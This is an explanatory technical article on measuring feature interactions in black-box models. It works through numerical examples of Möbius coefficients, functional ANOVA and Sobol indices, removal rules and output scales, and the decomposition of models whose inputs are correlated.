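# Feature interactions in black-box models: measuring them and splitting a model into low-order parts

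## What a feature interaction is

In statistics and machine learning, a feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more inputs on an output that cannot be reproduced by adding up their separate effects. The inputs, or features, can be the columns of a table, the words of a prompt or the patches of an image. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the phrase "not good" as a simple example. A model that scores film reviews has to treat the two words together, because "good" by itself signals praise.

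Tsang and colleagues trace the idea of an interaction to agricultural field trials that John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert began in the 1840s at Rothamsted in England. These trials covered every combination of several treatments. In 1926 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only such factorial designs give information about interactions, when many researchers preferred to vary one thing at a time. Testing each combination on a trained model takes one query.

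*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) defines a black-box model as a function from input vectors to real numbers. An analyst can query the model, by choosing an input and observing the output, but cannot read its internal workings. The interaction statistics that Friedman and Popescu constructed in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) need only the model's outputs at chosen inputs, so they apply to any kind of model.

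### Two yes/no features

Take a model that prices houses, in thousands, from two yes/no features: whether the house is large and whether the location is good. Write f(1,0) for a large house in a bad location, and so on. Suppose four queries give f(0,0) = 150, f(1,0) = 200, f(0,1) = 180 and f(1,1) = 250. Size alone adds 50 and location alone adds 30, so a purely additive model would price the large, well-placed house at 230. The actual output is 20 higher, and that 20 is the interaction:

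f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 250 − 200 − 180 + 150 = 20.

Size adds 50 to the price in a bad location and 70 in a good one. Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* splits similar house-price tables in the same way, into a constant, one effect for each feature and a remainder. For two yes/no features, the remainder is zero exactly when the model is additive.

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, compute the same contrast for trials of two treatments, using the response rates of the four patient groups. They also warn that, if both features have some effect, the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. If the model had predicted a price of 240 for the large, well-placed house, the interaction would be 10 in money and zero in the logarithm of the price, because 240 × 150 = 200 × 180. Similarly, if two words each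 add 1 to a classifier's log-odds, starting from even odds, they do not interact on that scale, but the contrast on the probability scale is about −0.08. An analyst therefore has to choose the output scale before looking for interactions, and a reported interaction means little unless the scale is stated.

### Continuous features and larger groups

For features with many values, Friedman and Popescu say that x_i and x_j interact if the change in the output from changing x_i depends on the value of x_j. When the function is smooth, this amounts to a non-zero mixed partial derivative somewhere that matters:

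E[(∂²f / ∂x_i ∂x_j)²] > 0,

where E is the average over the inputs. If there is no interaction, the function splits into two parts,

f(x) = g(x without x_i) + h(x without x_j),

and each part may depend on all the other features in any way. The link between the two statements is short. Differentiating the sum with respect to x_i removes g, and differentiating the result with respect to x_j removes h; in the other direction, integrating a mixed derivative of zero gives back two such parts. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, illustrate this with sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃, where x₁ interacts with x₂ and with x₃, but x₂ and x₃ do not interact with each other.

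Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Tsang and colleagues point out that the derivative criterion does not apply to such piecewise-linear models. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a mixed derivative of zero everywhere except along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the derivative does not exist. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) shows that the function is still not additive by comparing its outputs at the corners of a rectangle. With corners at −1 and 1, the outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the four-cell contrast is 2. Finite differences of this kind are the safer test for a black box, which may not be smooth.

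The splitting form extends to groups of any size. A group of k features has an interaction of order k if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of those features, so an interaction between two features has order two. Sorokina and colleagues give x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ as a function with all three pairwise interactions but no interaction of order three, and x₁ raised to the power x₂ + x₃ as a function that does have an interaction of order three.

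A triple can interact only if all of its pairs do. If x₁ and x₂ do not interact, then f is the sum of one function that does not depend on x₁ and another that does not depend on x₂. Neither function depends on all the variables of a triple containing x₁ and x₂, so that triple does not interact either. Sorokina and colleagues use this to narrow their search. After testing all pairs, they need to test only the triples whose three pairs all interact.

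### Removing features: v(S) and the Möbius coefficient

Words in a sentence have no natural 0 and 1, so analysts treat each feature of a given input as either known or removed. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. For example, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) keeps words 1, 2, 5 and 6 of the sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original" and replaces "truly" and "elevated" with a mask token. The output must be a single number. For a classifier, the paper uses the log-odds score of the predicted class, and for a model that writes text, it uses a measure of how improbable the original answer becomes under the masked input.

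For tabular data, a common choice is to replace removed features with a baseline value. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two alternatives. The first averages the model's output over values of the removed features drawn from the data regardless of the known features, and the second averages over values that are typical given the known features. These rules generally produce different v(S), and so different interactions for the same model and input.

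Given v, the Möbius coefficient m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller group inside S accounts for. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. It comes from inclusion and exclusion over all subsets L of S:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summed over L ⊆ S.

For a pair, this is the four-cell contrast again. For a triple, it is the value of all three features together, minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single features, minus the value of the empty set. For example, the house-price model could include a garden as a third feature. The baseline is then a small house in a bad location without a garden, and the house to explain is a large one in a good location with a garden.

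| Known features S | v(S) | Calculation | m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| size | 200 | 200 − 150 | 50 |
| location | 180 | 180 − 150 | 30 |
| garden | 160 | 160 − 150 | 10 |
| size, location | 250 | 250 − 200 − 180 + 150 | 20 |
| size, garden | 225 | 225 − 200 − 160 + 150 | 15 |
| location, garden | 190 | 190 − 180 − 160 + 150 | 0 |
| all three | 290 | 290 − 250 − 225 − 190 + 200 + 180 + 160 − 150 | 15 |

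The last column adds up to 290, the model's price for the house. In every row, v(S) likewise equals the sum of the coefficients of all groups inside S. For size and garden, the sum is 150 + 50 + 10 + 15 = 225. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the Möbius coefficients are the only numbers with this property. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses the same property to account for the change in output between a baseline and a counterfactual input.

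The coefficient for location and garden is zero, but the two features do interact. In a large house, a garden adds 25 in a bad location and 40 in a good one. The extra 15 comes from the coefficient of the triple. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that two features interact if and only if some component containing both is non-zero. A component is one term of a decomposition and depends only on the features in one group. The pruning rule above therefore holds for interactions defined this way, but not for Möbius coefficients. Dropping the triple because one of its pairs has a coefficient of zero would lose 15 of the 290.

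*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example from language. It reports the coefficients for a sentiment classifier's score on the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair has a strongly positive one. All the coefficients sum to the score, +0.98. Masking "never" removes the coefficient of every group that contains the word, and the score falls to −0.96.

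### One prediction or a whole dataset

The house-price table explains the prediction for one house, which may not show whether size and location interact across the whole dataset. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and both features have a baseline of zero, the pair's Möbius coefficient is x₁x₂, which is 6 for the input (2, 3), −6 for (2, −3) and zero for (0, 3). A coefficient of zero for one input therefore does not rule out an interaction in the model, and averaging raw coefficients over a dataset can hide a strong interaction because positive and negative values cancel.

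Dataset-level measures avoid the cancellation by using squares or variances. Fumagalli and colleagues define one value function for a single prediction and two for a dataset. One of the dataset functions measures how much the predictions vary when only the features in S are known, and the other measures how accurate those predictions are. The variance version leads to functional ANOVA, which splits a function into components of every order with respect to a distribution of the inputs.

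### Interaction and correlation

Interaction is a property of the function a model computes, whereas correlation is a property of the data. A model that outputs x₁ + x₂ has no interaction even if the two features are nearly identical in every row, while a model that outputs x₁x₂ has one even if the features are independent. Sorokina and colleagues stress this distinction because some authors also use "interaction" to mean correlation.

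Scores that measure how well features predict the target mix up interactions between features with dependencies between them. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a house-price model in which longitude and latitude predict little alone but a lot together, because together they give the location. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone, but longitude and latitude can replace it. The paper also gives an example in which the effects of interaction and dependence cancel. The target is x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, and the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains half the variance of the target and both together explain all of it, exactly as for x₁ + x₂ with independent features. Comparing predictive power across subsets of features therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, although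 the first has a large interaction and the second has none.

The removal rule can also make correlated features appear to interact. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are standardised and normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and a removed feature is replaced by its expected value given the known one. At the input (1, 1), the output is 2 with both features known, 1.5 with only one known and 0 with neither, so the pair's Möbius coefficient is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1. The model is additive, so this coefficient reflects only the redundancy between its inputs. Replacing removed features with baseline values instead gives a coefficient of zero.

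During training, a model can also learn an interaction that is absent from the process that generated the data. If the true relationship is x₁² and x₂ is almost a copy of x₁, a model that has learned x₁x₂ predicts almost equally well. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious. An auditor should report them because they are part of the model, but a scientist who uses the model to learn about the world should not.

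### How much an explanation captures, and how many groups there are

Nobody reads a full list of coefficients for a long input, so an explanation keeps a few and drops the rest. R² measures how much of the model's behaviour survives. Writing v̂(S) for the output that the explanation predicts and v̄ for the mean of v over all subsets,

R² = 1 − Σ (v̂(S) − v(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²,

with both sums over all subsets S. A value of 1 means perfect reproduction, and a negative value means that the explanation predicts worse than the constant v̄ would. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, call this quantity faithfulness and estimate it on 10,000 random maskings of each input, because the full sum is out of reach for long texts. For a dataset-level surrogate (a simpler model fitted to the black box's outputs) the sums run over rows of data.

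In the three-feature house example, keeping only the constant and the single-feature coefficients gives an R² of 0.80, and adding the pairwise coefficients raises it to 0.99. But an additive formula refitted by least squares reaches 0.96 with no interaction terms. It does so with a size coefficient of about 71 instead of 50, and its prediction for the full house is still 16 too low. An additive formula can therefore have a high R² even when the prediction the analyst wants to explain contains a sizeable interaction.

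The formula in *Learning to Understand* does not subtract the mean in the denominator, which makes no difference there because Kang and colleagues generally centre v first. For the uncentred house prices, the same formula would give 0.99 instead of 0.80.

The number of candidate groups grows quickly with their order. Among 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 75,287,520 groups of five. The number of groups of every size is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is why Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, call exhaustive analysis infeasible. The number of model runs also grows. Computing Möbius coefficients for all pairs of 100 features takes 5,051 values of v, and computing them for all groups of up to five takes more than 79 million. Most tools therefore stop at pairs or other small groups, and may miss effects that appear only in larger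 ones.

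## Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

The same model can be split in many ways, so an analyst needs a rule for how much each group of features contributes before keeping the small groups and dropping the rest. For example, two different splits both reproduce the earlier house prices of 150, 200, 180 and 250. If we start from the price of a small house in a bad location, the price of a large house in a good location is 150 + 50 + 30 + 20, and the interaction is the final 20. If we start from the average of the four prices, it is 195 + 30 + 20 + 5, and the interaction is 5.

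Without a rule for the split, the components can be changed in any way that keeps their sum equal to the model. Molnar's chapter *Functional Decomposition* adds the number of shoes the reader owns to one main effect and subtracts it from the component for all the features together. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) found a more realistic example in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. In their boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the raw latitude–longitude term was highest at a point in the Pacific Ocean. The peak disappeared when they moved everything that latitude or longitude alone could explain out of the interaction, which left every prediction unchanged.

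### The recursive formula

Functional ANOVA supplies the rule. Owen, Dick and Chen (2013), in *Higher order Sobol' indices*, trace it to Wassily Hoeffding's work of 1948 and describe a second route that Ilya Sobol′ found in 1969, building the components up from simple step functions. Giles Hooker applied it to machine-learning models in 2004. Each component comes from the ones below it:

f_S(x) = E[f(x_S, X_−S)] − Σ f_T(x), summed over all groups T strictly inside S.

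Here x_S holds the values of the features in S, and X_−S stands for random draws of all the others. The component for S is the model's output averaged over X_−S with x_S held fixed, minus the components of every smaller group inside S, including the constant.

Suppose the four kinds of house are equally common. The constant is the average price, 195. Large houses average 225, so the main effect of being large is 225 − 195 = 30, and that of being small is −30. Houses in good locations average 215, so the main effect of a good location is 20, and that of a bad one is −20. Size and location together determine the price, so the interaction is the price minus the constant and both main effects. For the large house in a good location, this is 250 − 195 − 30 − 20 = 5. It is also 5 for the small house in a bad location, and −5 for the other two.

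The average E[f(x_S, X_−S)], before any subtraction, is the partial dependence of the model on S, which analysts often plot for one or two features. To estimate it at one value of a feature, they set the feature to that value in every row of the data, run the model on all the rows and average the outputs. With 1,000 rows, a 20-point curve takes 20,000 model evaluations and a 20-by-20 surface takes 400,000.

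The partial dependence surface for two features contains the constant and both main effects as well as the interaction. For the large, well-placed house, the surface has a height of 250, of which the interaction is 5. Adding up the partial dependence of every group of features would count the lower-order effects many times, so partial dependence gives a decomposition only after those effects are subtracted from each group's partial dependence.

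### Why the variances add up

When the features are independent, each component averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever the values of the others. This holds for a main effect because its formula subtracts the average. For a pair, averaging the formula for f₁₂ over x₂ turns the first term into the partial dependence on x₁, which equals the constant plus f₁. The formula subtracts both of these, and the other term it subtracts, f₂, averages to zero, so f₁₂ also averages to zero. The same argument extends to triples and all higher orders.

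*On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) uses this property to show that different components are orthogonal, or uncorrelated. Any two different components have at least one feature that belongs to only one of them. For f₁ and f₁₂, that feature is x₂. Averaging their product over x₂ gives zero, because f₁ does not depend on x₂ and f₁₂ averages to zero over x₂. The product's overall average is therefore also zero. Independence matters because the average over x₂ has to use the same distribution at every value of x₁.

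Squaring the whole sum and averaging it then leaves only the squares, so that

Var f = Σ Var f_S, summed over all non-empty groups S.

In the house example, the variances are 900 for size, 400 for location and 25 for the interaction. They add up to 1,325, the variance of the four prices. If features are correlated, the products no longer average to zero, and the variances no longer add up to the total. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) credits Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007) with extending the decomposition to dependent inputs.

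### Sobol indices and the superset measure

A component's Sobol index is its variance divided by the total variance. Here the index is 68% for size, 30% for location and 2% for their interaction. With more features, analysts usually want sums of these indices over many components. The two Sobol indices for a group S and Hooker's superset measure differ only in which components they include.

*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) illustrates the indices with a product of eight factors, each depending on one feature and averaging 1. The first two factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The main effects of x₁ and x₂ each account for 0.329 of the variance, and their interaction accounts for 0.110.

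| Measure for a group S | Components included | S = {x₁} | S = {x₁, x₂} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Sobol index | those with no feature outside S | 0.329 | 0.769 |
| Total Sobol index | those with at least one feature from S | 0.497 | 0.870 |
| Superset measure | those with every feature in S | 0.497 | 0.124 |

The gap between 0.329 and 0.497 is the share of variance from all the interactions that involve x₁. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) recommends reading the two indices together, taking close values to mean that the feature does not interact and a large gap to mean strong interactions. The gap does not identify which features x₁ interacts with. The superset measure for the pair exceeds the pair's own 0.110 because it also includes the triples and larger groups that contain both features.

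Sobol′ also shows that if an analyst keeps only the components up to some order, the share of variance lost is the sum of the indices of the dropped components. For the eight-factor product, the main effects alone reach an R² of 0.78, and adding the pairwise interactions raises it to 0.98. The chemist Herschel Rabitz had suggested that low-order interactions often have the main impact on a model's output, and Sobol′ offered the sum of the dropped indices as a way to check this.

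The total index and the superset measure can both be estimated without computing the full decomposition. For the total index, an analyst runs the model on a random input, redraws only the features in S, runs it again and takes half the average squared change. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) notes that the superset measure is also based on the mean square of a contrast. For a pair of features, this is the four-cell contrast, which uses two random values of each feature and holds the other features fixed. A quarter of its mean square is the superset measure before division by the total variance. Each draw takes four model runs, regardless of the number of features.

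In another model of Californian house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no main effect but a strong total effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. Their score for the latitude–longitude pair alone was negative. A variance cannot be negative, so this score also reflects the correlation between the inputs.

### What removing a feature means

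The recursive formula averages over the features outside S, but the analyst has to choose which values go into the average. Fumagalli and colleagues define a version of functional ANOVA for each of the three removal rules in the previous section.

With **baseline** removal, v(S) = f(x_S, b_−S), where b is the reference input, and the components explain how the output changes from b to x. With **marginal** removal, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_−S)], which is partial dependence evaluated at one input. It describes the model's average output when the features in S take the given values. With **conditional** removal, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which is the best prediction of the model's output given only the features in S. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, repeat the common summary that marginal explanations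 are "true to the model" and conditional ones are "true to the data".

When features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same result. If the model is also linear in each feature when the others are fixed, as x₁x₂ is, using a baseline at the features' means gives that result too. In other cases, the results can differ.

Fumagalli and colleagues work out the components of f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂. With baseline removal at reference values b₁ and b₂, the interaction is β₁₂(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂) and the main effect of x₁ is (β₁ + β₁₂b₂)(x₁ − b₁). The slope for x₁ therefore depends on the reference value of x₂. Reading β₁ as "the effect of x₁" in a regression with a product term implicitly sets that reference value to 0.

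They also prove that, for a single input, the Möbius coefficients of v are the functional ANOVA components evaluated at that input. This is because, for every S, the components for the subsets of S add up to v(S), and only the Möbius coefficients have that property. The Möbius table for the three-feature house therefore lists the components of a functional ANOVA with a baseline, evaluated at that house.

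Like the location–garden coefficient, a component leaves out what its features do in larger groups. Fumagalli and colleagues call m(S) the pure effect and the sum of m(T) over all groups T containing S the full effect. For a single word, the pure effect is the change from adding it to a fully masked sentence, and the full effect is the change from restoring it to an otherwise complete one. When they scored "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" with a sentiment model, "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive full effect, because its positive contribution comes from interactions with other words. Shapley values, which a later section covers, lie between these two ways of counting interactions.

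### The same product under different inputs

A model that outputs 1 only when two yes/no features are both 1 computes f = x₁x₂. This formula has an interaction term and no main effects. Molnar's chapter questions whether a product of positive features is purely an interaction, because raising x₁ then raises the output at every value of x₂, which looks like a main effect. Both views are defensible, and they correspond to different removal rules.

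Let the features be independent, each equal to 1 with probability p. The recursive formula gives

f_∅ = p², f₁ = p(x₁ − p), f₂ = p(x₂ − p), f₁₂ = (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p).

Each main effect has variance p³(1 − p), and the interaction has variance p²(1 − p)². At p = 1/2 all three variances equal 1/16, so the interaction accounts for a third of the total variance. In general, its share is (1 − p)/(1 + p). The table lists this share and shows how the output of 1 at the input (1, 1) is split into its parts.

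| Removal rule | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | Interaction | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| average, p = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 82% |
| average, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| average, p = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5% |
| baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The four-cell contrast is 1 in every row, so the interaction is always present. Its variance is 0.0081 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, but its share of the total variance differs because each main effect has a variance of 0.0009 at p = 0.1 and 0.0729 at p = 0.9. When x₂ is nearly always 1, the product nearly always equals x₁, so an additive formula does well. Two auditors who examine this model on different populations could correctly report interaction shares of 82% (p = 0.1) and 5% (p = 0.9).

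Bastian and Rabitz (2018) show in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* that for larger polynomials, too, the input distribution determines how well a few low-order terms can represent them. A good low-order fit on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of a good fit on another.

Whether two models have the same interaction component can also depend on the feature distribution. Lengerich and colleagues show that when both features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, "x₁ and x₂" has the same interaction component as "x₁ or x₂", apart from the sign. They use this to reinterpret an earlier simulation by Wright, Ziegler and König, whose results had suggested that random forests learn interactions poorly. Two of the simulation's data-generating formulas were x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Under this distribution, their interactions are identical, but the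 main effects are three times as strong in the second formula. The results then suggest, more specifically, that random forests recover an interaction more readily when its features have strong main effects.

Lengerich and colleagues studied a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a score of reoffending risk that informs bail decisions in the United States. They found that the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the distribution they used. They write in one passage that the effects occasionally changed sign and in another that they did not, so only the change in strength is clear.

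### The output scale

The second choice is the output scale, because an interaction can vanish on a log scale, as in the house price example. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths a year per 1,000 patients with neither of two risk factors, 200 with the first, 150 with the second and 300 with both. The interaction is 50 deaths on the raw scale and zero on the log scale, because the first factor doubles the rate and the second multiplies it by 1.5, whether or not the other is present.

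The Cox model, a standard tool for predicting survival times in medicine, works this way. It adds up the features' effects on the logarithm of the hazard, the death rate at a given moment among patients still alive. Langbein and colleagues prove that a Cox model with independent features and no interaction terms still has interactions on the hazard and survival probability scales. Those on the survival probability scale can also change over time. If the four death rates above stay constant, the contrast in the probability of being alive is about −0.03 after one year and +0.06 after ten.

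In one application, Langbein and colleagues analysed a boosted-tree model of survival with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative, which the researchers read as a sign of redundancy in the model. The one-year figure above is also negative, though it comes from a model with no interaction on the log-hazard scale. We therefore cannot tell from the sign alone whether the model learned a redundancy or the interaction is an effect of the survival scale.

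In the other application, a neural network combined tissue images and clinical records from 990 breast-cancer patients. For one patient at 4.24 years, Langbein and colleagues compared the probability of surviving to that time with the probability of dying at that time. The effects had opposite signs, as expected, but the pattern of interactions also partly differed, especially among the image patches.

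Classifiers raise the same issue, since many add up a score and pass it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study such a model with two independent, normally distributed features. Each feature's contribution to the score, which is the log-odds in a logistic model, depends only on its own value, but its contribution to the probability also depends on the other feature's value and on how widely both features vary.

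Their formulas show that an input where both features are exactly average can have an interaction on the probability scale but none on the score. One example is a probit model, whose curve is the cumulative normal distribution, with an intercept of 1 and features with standard deviations of 2 and 1. On the score, both main effects and the interaction are zero. The average probability is 0.66 with neither feature known, 0.76 with only the first known, 0.67 with only the second and 0.84 with both, so the interaction is 0.07. Learning that a feature is average doesn't change the expected score, but it removes uncertainty, which changes the average probability because the probability scale is curved.

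A yes/no decision is even less additive. Owen and colleagues point out that squaring a sum of one-feature functions creates pairwise interactions, while applying a threshold to the sum may create interactions of every order. Kumar and Chandran add that contributions to a decision jump at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants can receive very different explanations. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that even the order of a model's most important features changed between the log-odds and probability scales.

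### Making the choices

The removal rule has to be chosen first because it determines what each component is measured against. A baseline suits a question that already names a comparison, such as why one loan applicant scored lower than a particular approved applicant. It needs one model run per group and no data beyond the reference input. The reference has to be defensible because a poor choice can hide an interaction. In the table above, the baseline (1, 1) makes the interaction zero for the input where both features are present.

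Marginal removal suits an audit of how a model behaves over a population. It gives no credit to a feature the model ignores. Fumagalli and colleagues averaged over 512 background rows in their experiments, so a pair's Möbius coefficient takes about 2,000 model runs instead of four. The main objection is that when features are correlated, the model has to run on combinations that rarely or never occur.

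Conditional removal avoids such combinations and suits questions about what can be inferred from the known features, including about the missing ones. However, it requires estimating conditional distributions, which is hard with many features, and it can assign a large component to a feature that the model does not use. In a simulation by Fumagalli and colleagues with correlations of 0.9, a pure noise feature had as large a pure effect as the three features that determined the target. Marginal removal is the better default for judging the model itself, unless the correlations are strong.

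The analyst next chooses the output scale. The scale on which a model adds up its terms, such as log-odds or log-hazard, usually gives the shortest list of interactions, and Langbein and colleagues favour the log-hazard for showing the model's structure without artefacts of the transformation. A probability or a sum of money is preferable when people act on that number. Kumar and Chandran give the example of a bank that uses a credit model's probability to estimate its default rate and the same model's yes/no output to accept or reject applications. The analyst should transform each output before averaging, because the average of the log-odds is not the log-odds of the average. If the outputs are stored, repeating the analysis on a second scale takes little extra computation.

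A pair's score can count only the pair's own (pure) component, or it can also include the larger groups that contain the pair (the superset measure). The pure component is right for rebuilding the model term by term. The superset measure is better for deciding whether it is safe to treat two features separately, because it is zero only if no component of any order contains both.

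## Decomposing a model whose inputs are correlated

The recursive formula of functional ANOVA separates main effects from interactions only when the features are independent. Correlation breaks it even for an additive model such as f = x₁ + x₂, where conditional removal earlier produced an interaction of −1 at the input (1, 1). For standard normal features with any correlation ρ, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is ρx₁, and the components are

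f₁ = (1 + ρ)x₁, f₂ = (1 + ρ)x₂, f₁₂ = −ρ(x₁ + x₂).

Each main effect contains part of the other feature's contribution, and the "interaction" subtracts what was counted twice. The interaction's variance is a share ρ² of the total, so an analyst would report an interaction of 25% at ρ = 0.5 and 81% at ρ = 0.9 for a model that has none. The shares also do not sum to 100%. At ρ = 0.5, each main effect has 75% of the variance, so the three components together have 175%.

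*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) reports the same problem in a simulation. The model was x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated inputs, and the usual indices for its three components were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.41, which sum to 1.7.

### Running the model where there is no data

Marginal removal returns x₁, x₂ and zero for the additive example, but it extrapolates, running the model on the rare or impossible combinations mentioned earlier. At ρ = 0.9, rows with x₁ = 2 have values of x₂ around 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Partial dependence sets x₁ to 2 in every row, so x₂ is around 0 instead, with a standard deviation of 1. In about 83% of these runs, x₂ is more than two of the smaller standard deviations from 1.8.

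Training barely constrains a model's outputs in such places. Suppose a second model also outputs x₁ + x₂, but subtracts 5 whenever the two features differ by more than 2. At ρ = 0.9 the two models disagree on about 8 rows in a million, so an ordinary test set cannot distinguish them. Under marginal removal they disagree in about 16% of the runs that draw both features separately, and the second model shows a sizeable interaction. That finding is useful to an auditor who worries about unusual or manipulated inputs, but misleading in a description of how the model behaves on the inputs it actually receives.

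Bénard (2025) similarly objects in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* that marginal averages rely heavily on regions with almost no data, where a tree ensemble can be inaccurate even if it is accurate on new data from the training distribution.

### Least squares under hierarchical orthogonality

Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007) kept the idea of a sum of components but replaced the recursive formula. Their version, the generalised functional ANOVA, chooses all the components together so as to minimise

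E[(f(X) − Σ f_S(X_S))²],

subject to

E[f_S(X_S) · g(X_T)] = 0 for every group T strictly inside S and every function g of X_T.

The constraint, hierarchical orthogonality, requires f₁₂ to be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone. It allows f₁ to be correlated with f₂, and f₁₂ with f₁₃, because in each pair neither set of inputs contains the other. If components of every order are allowed, they reproduce f exactly and the squared error is zero, so the constraints alone determine the split.

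For f = x₁ + x₂, the components x₁, x₂ and zero reproduce the model. Both main effects have mean zero, and a component of zero is uncorrelated with everything, so all the constraints hold. For any model of two features, Chastaing and colleagues turn the constraints into a pair of equations:

f₁(x₁) + E[f₂(X₂) | x₁] = E[f | x₁] − E[f],

f₂(x₂) + E[f₁(X₁) | x₂] = E[f | x₂] − E[f].

The conditional formula omits the second term on each left-hand side. In the example, the right-hand sides are (1 + ρ)x₁ and (1 + ρ)x₂, and the omitted terms are ρx₁ and ρx₂. Subtracting the omitted terms gives x₁ and x₂.

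To solve the equations, an analyst can start with f₂ = 0, solve the first equation for f₁, use the result to solve the second for f₂, and keep alternating. With ρ = 0.5, the coefficient of x₁ goes from 1.5 to 1.125 to 1.03 and converges to 1. Chastaing and colleagues estimate the conditional expectations by local regression, which needs only the model's outputs on the rows of the data.

In the simulation, the new shares were 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17. They add up to 1 because each share includes the component's covariance with the components it is not nested with. This covariance can make a share negative. For example, for 2x₁ − x₂ with ρ = 0.8, the shares are 133% for x₁ and −33% for x₂.

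The interaction's true share must be below 0.22, the figure the paper gives as exact. That figure treats the whole product x₁x₂, minus its mean, as the interaction. Because the inputs are correlated, the product is correlated with x₁², so part of it belongs to the main effects. The paper attributes the gap between its estimate and 0.22 to estimation error, but the estimate is probably more accurate than that gap suggests.

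Bénard's formulas for normal inputs show how large this effect can be. For f = x₁x₂, each main effect is ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x² − 1), and the interaction is what remains. Its share of the variance is ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))², which is 100% for independent features, 36% at ρ = 0.5 and 1% at ρ = 0.9. When x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, their product is close to x₁², so a function of one feature can approximate it. As with the yes/no product earlier, the four-cell contrast does not change with ρ, so a small interaction share does not prove that the model is additive.

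The generalised decomposition gives no effect to a feature that the model ignores, whereas conditional removal can. Bénard's test function is sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with six features whose pairwise correlations are all 0.5. The conditional formula assigns the unused x₅ a main effect of about 0.5(x₅² − 1), while the generalised decomposition assigns it zero. If f is a sum of two functions, the generalised decomposition also sets a component to zero unless one of those functions uses all of the component's features.

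### When the solution exists and is unique

Stone and Hooker assumed that the inputs fill a box, such as all values between 0 and 1, with a density that stays between two positive constants. Chastaing and colleagues relaxed this to a condition on every split of the features into two groups: the joint density must be at least a fixed fraction M of the product of the two groups' densities. Any combination that could occur if the groups were independent must therefore occur at a rate not too far below the independent one. Two correlated normal features fail even this condition. If the correlation is positive, for example, a very high value of one feature with a very low value of the other becomes arbitrarily rare compared with the independent case.

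*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decomposition exists and is unique under two different conditions. The first is that two groups of features share no information beyond the features they have in common. This rules out a column that duplicates another or equals the sum of two others. The second is that a matrix with one row and one column for each group of features is positive definite. Its diagonal entries are 1, and each other entry is minus the strongest correlation between any function of one group and any function of the other, after taking out what the groups share. For two normal features the strongest correlation is |ρ|, so both conditions hold whenever |ρ| is below 1. The only solution to the opening example is then x₁, x₂ and zero.

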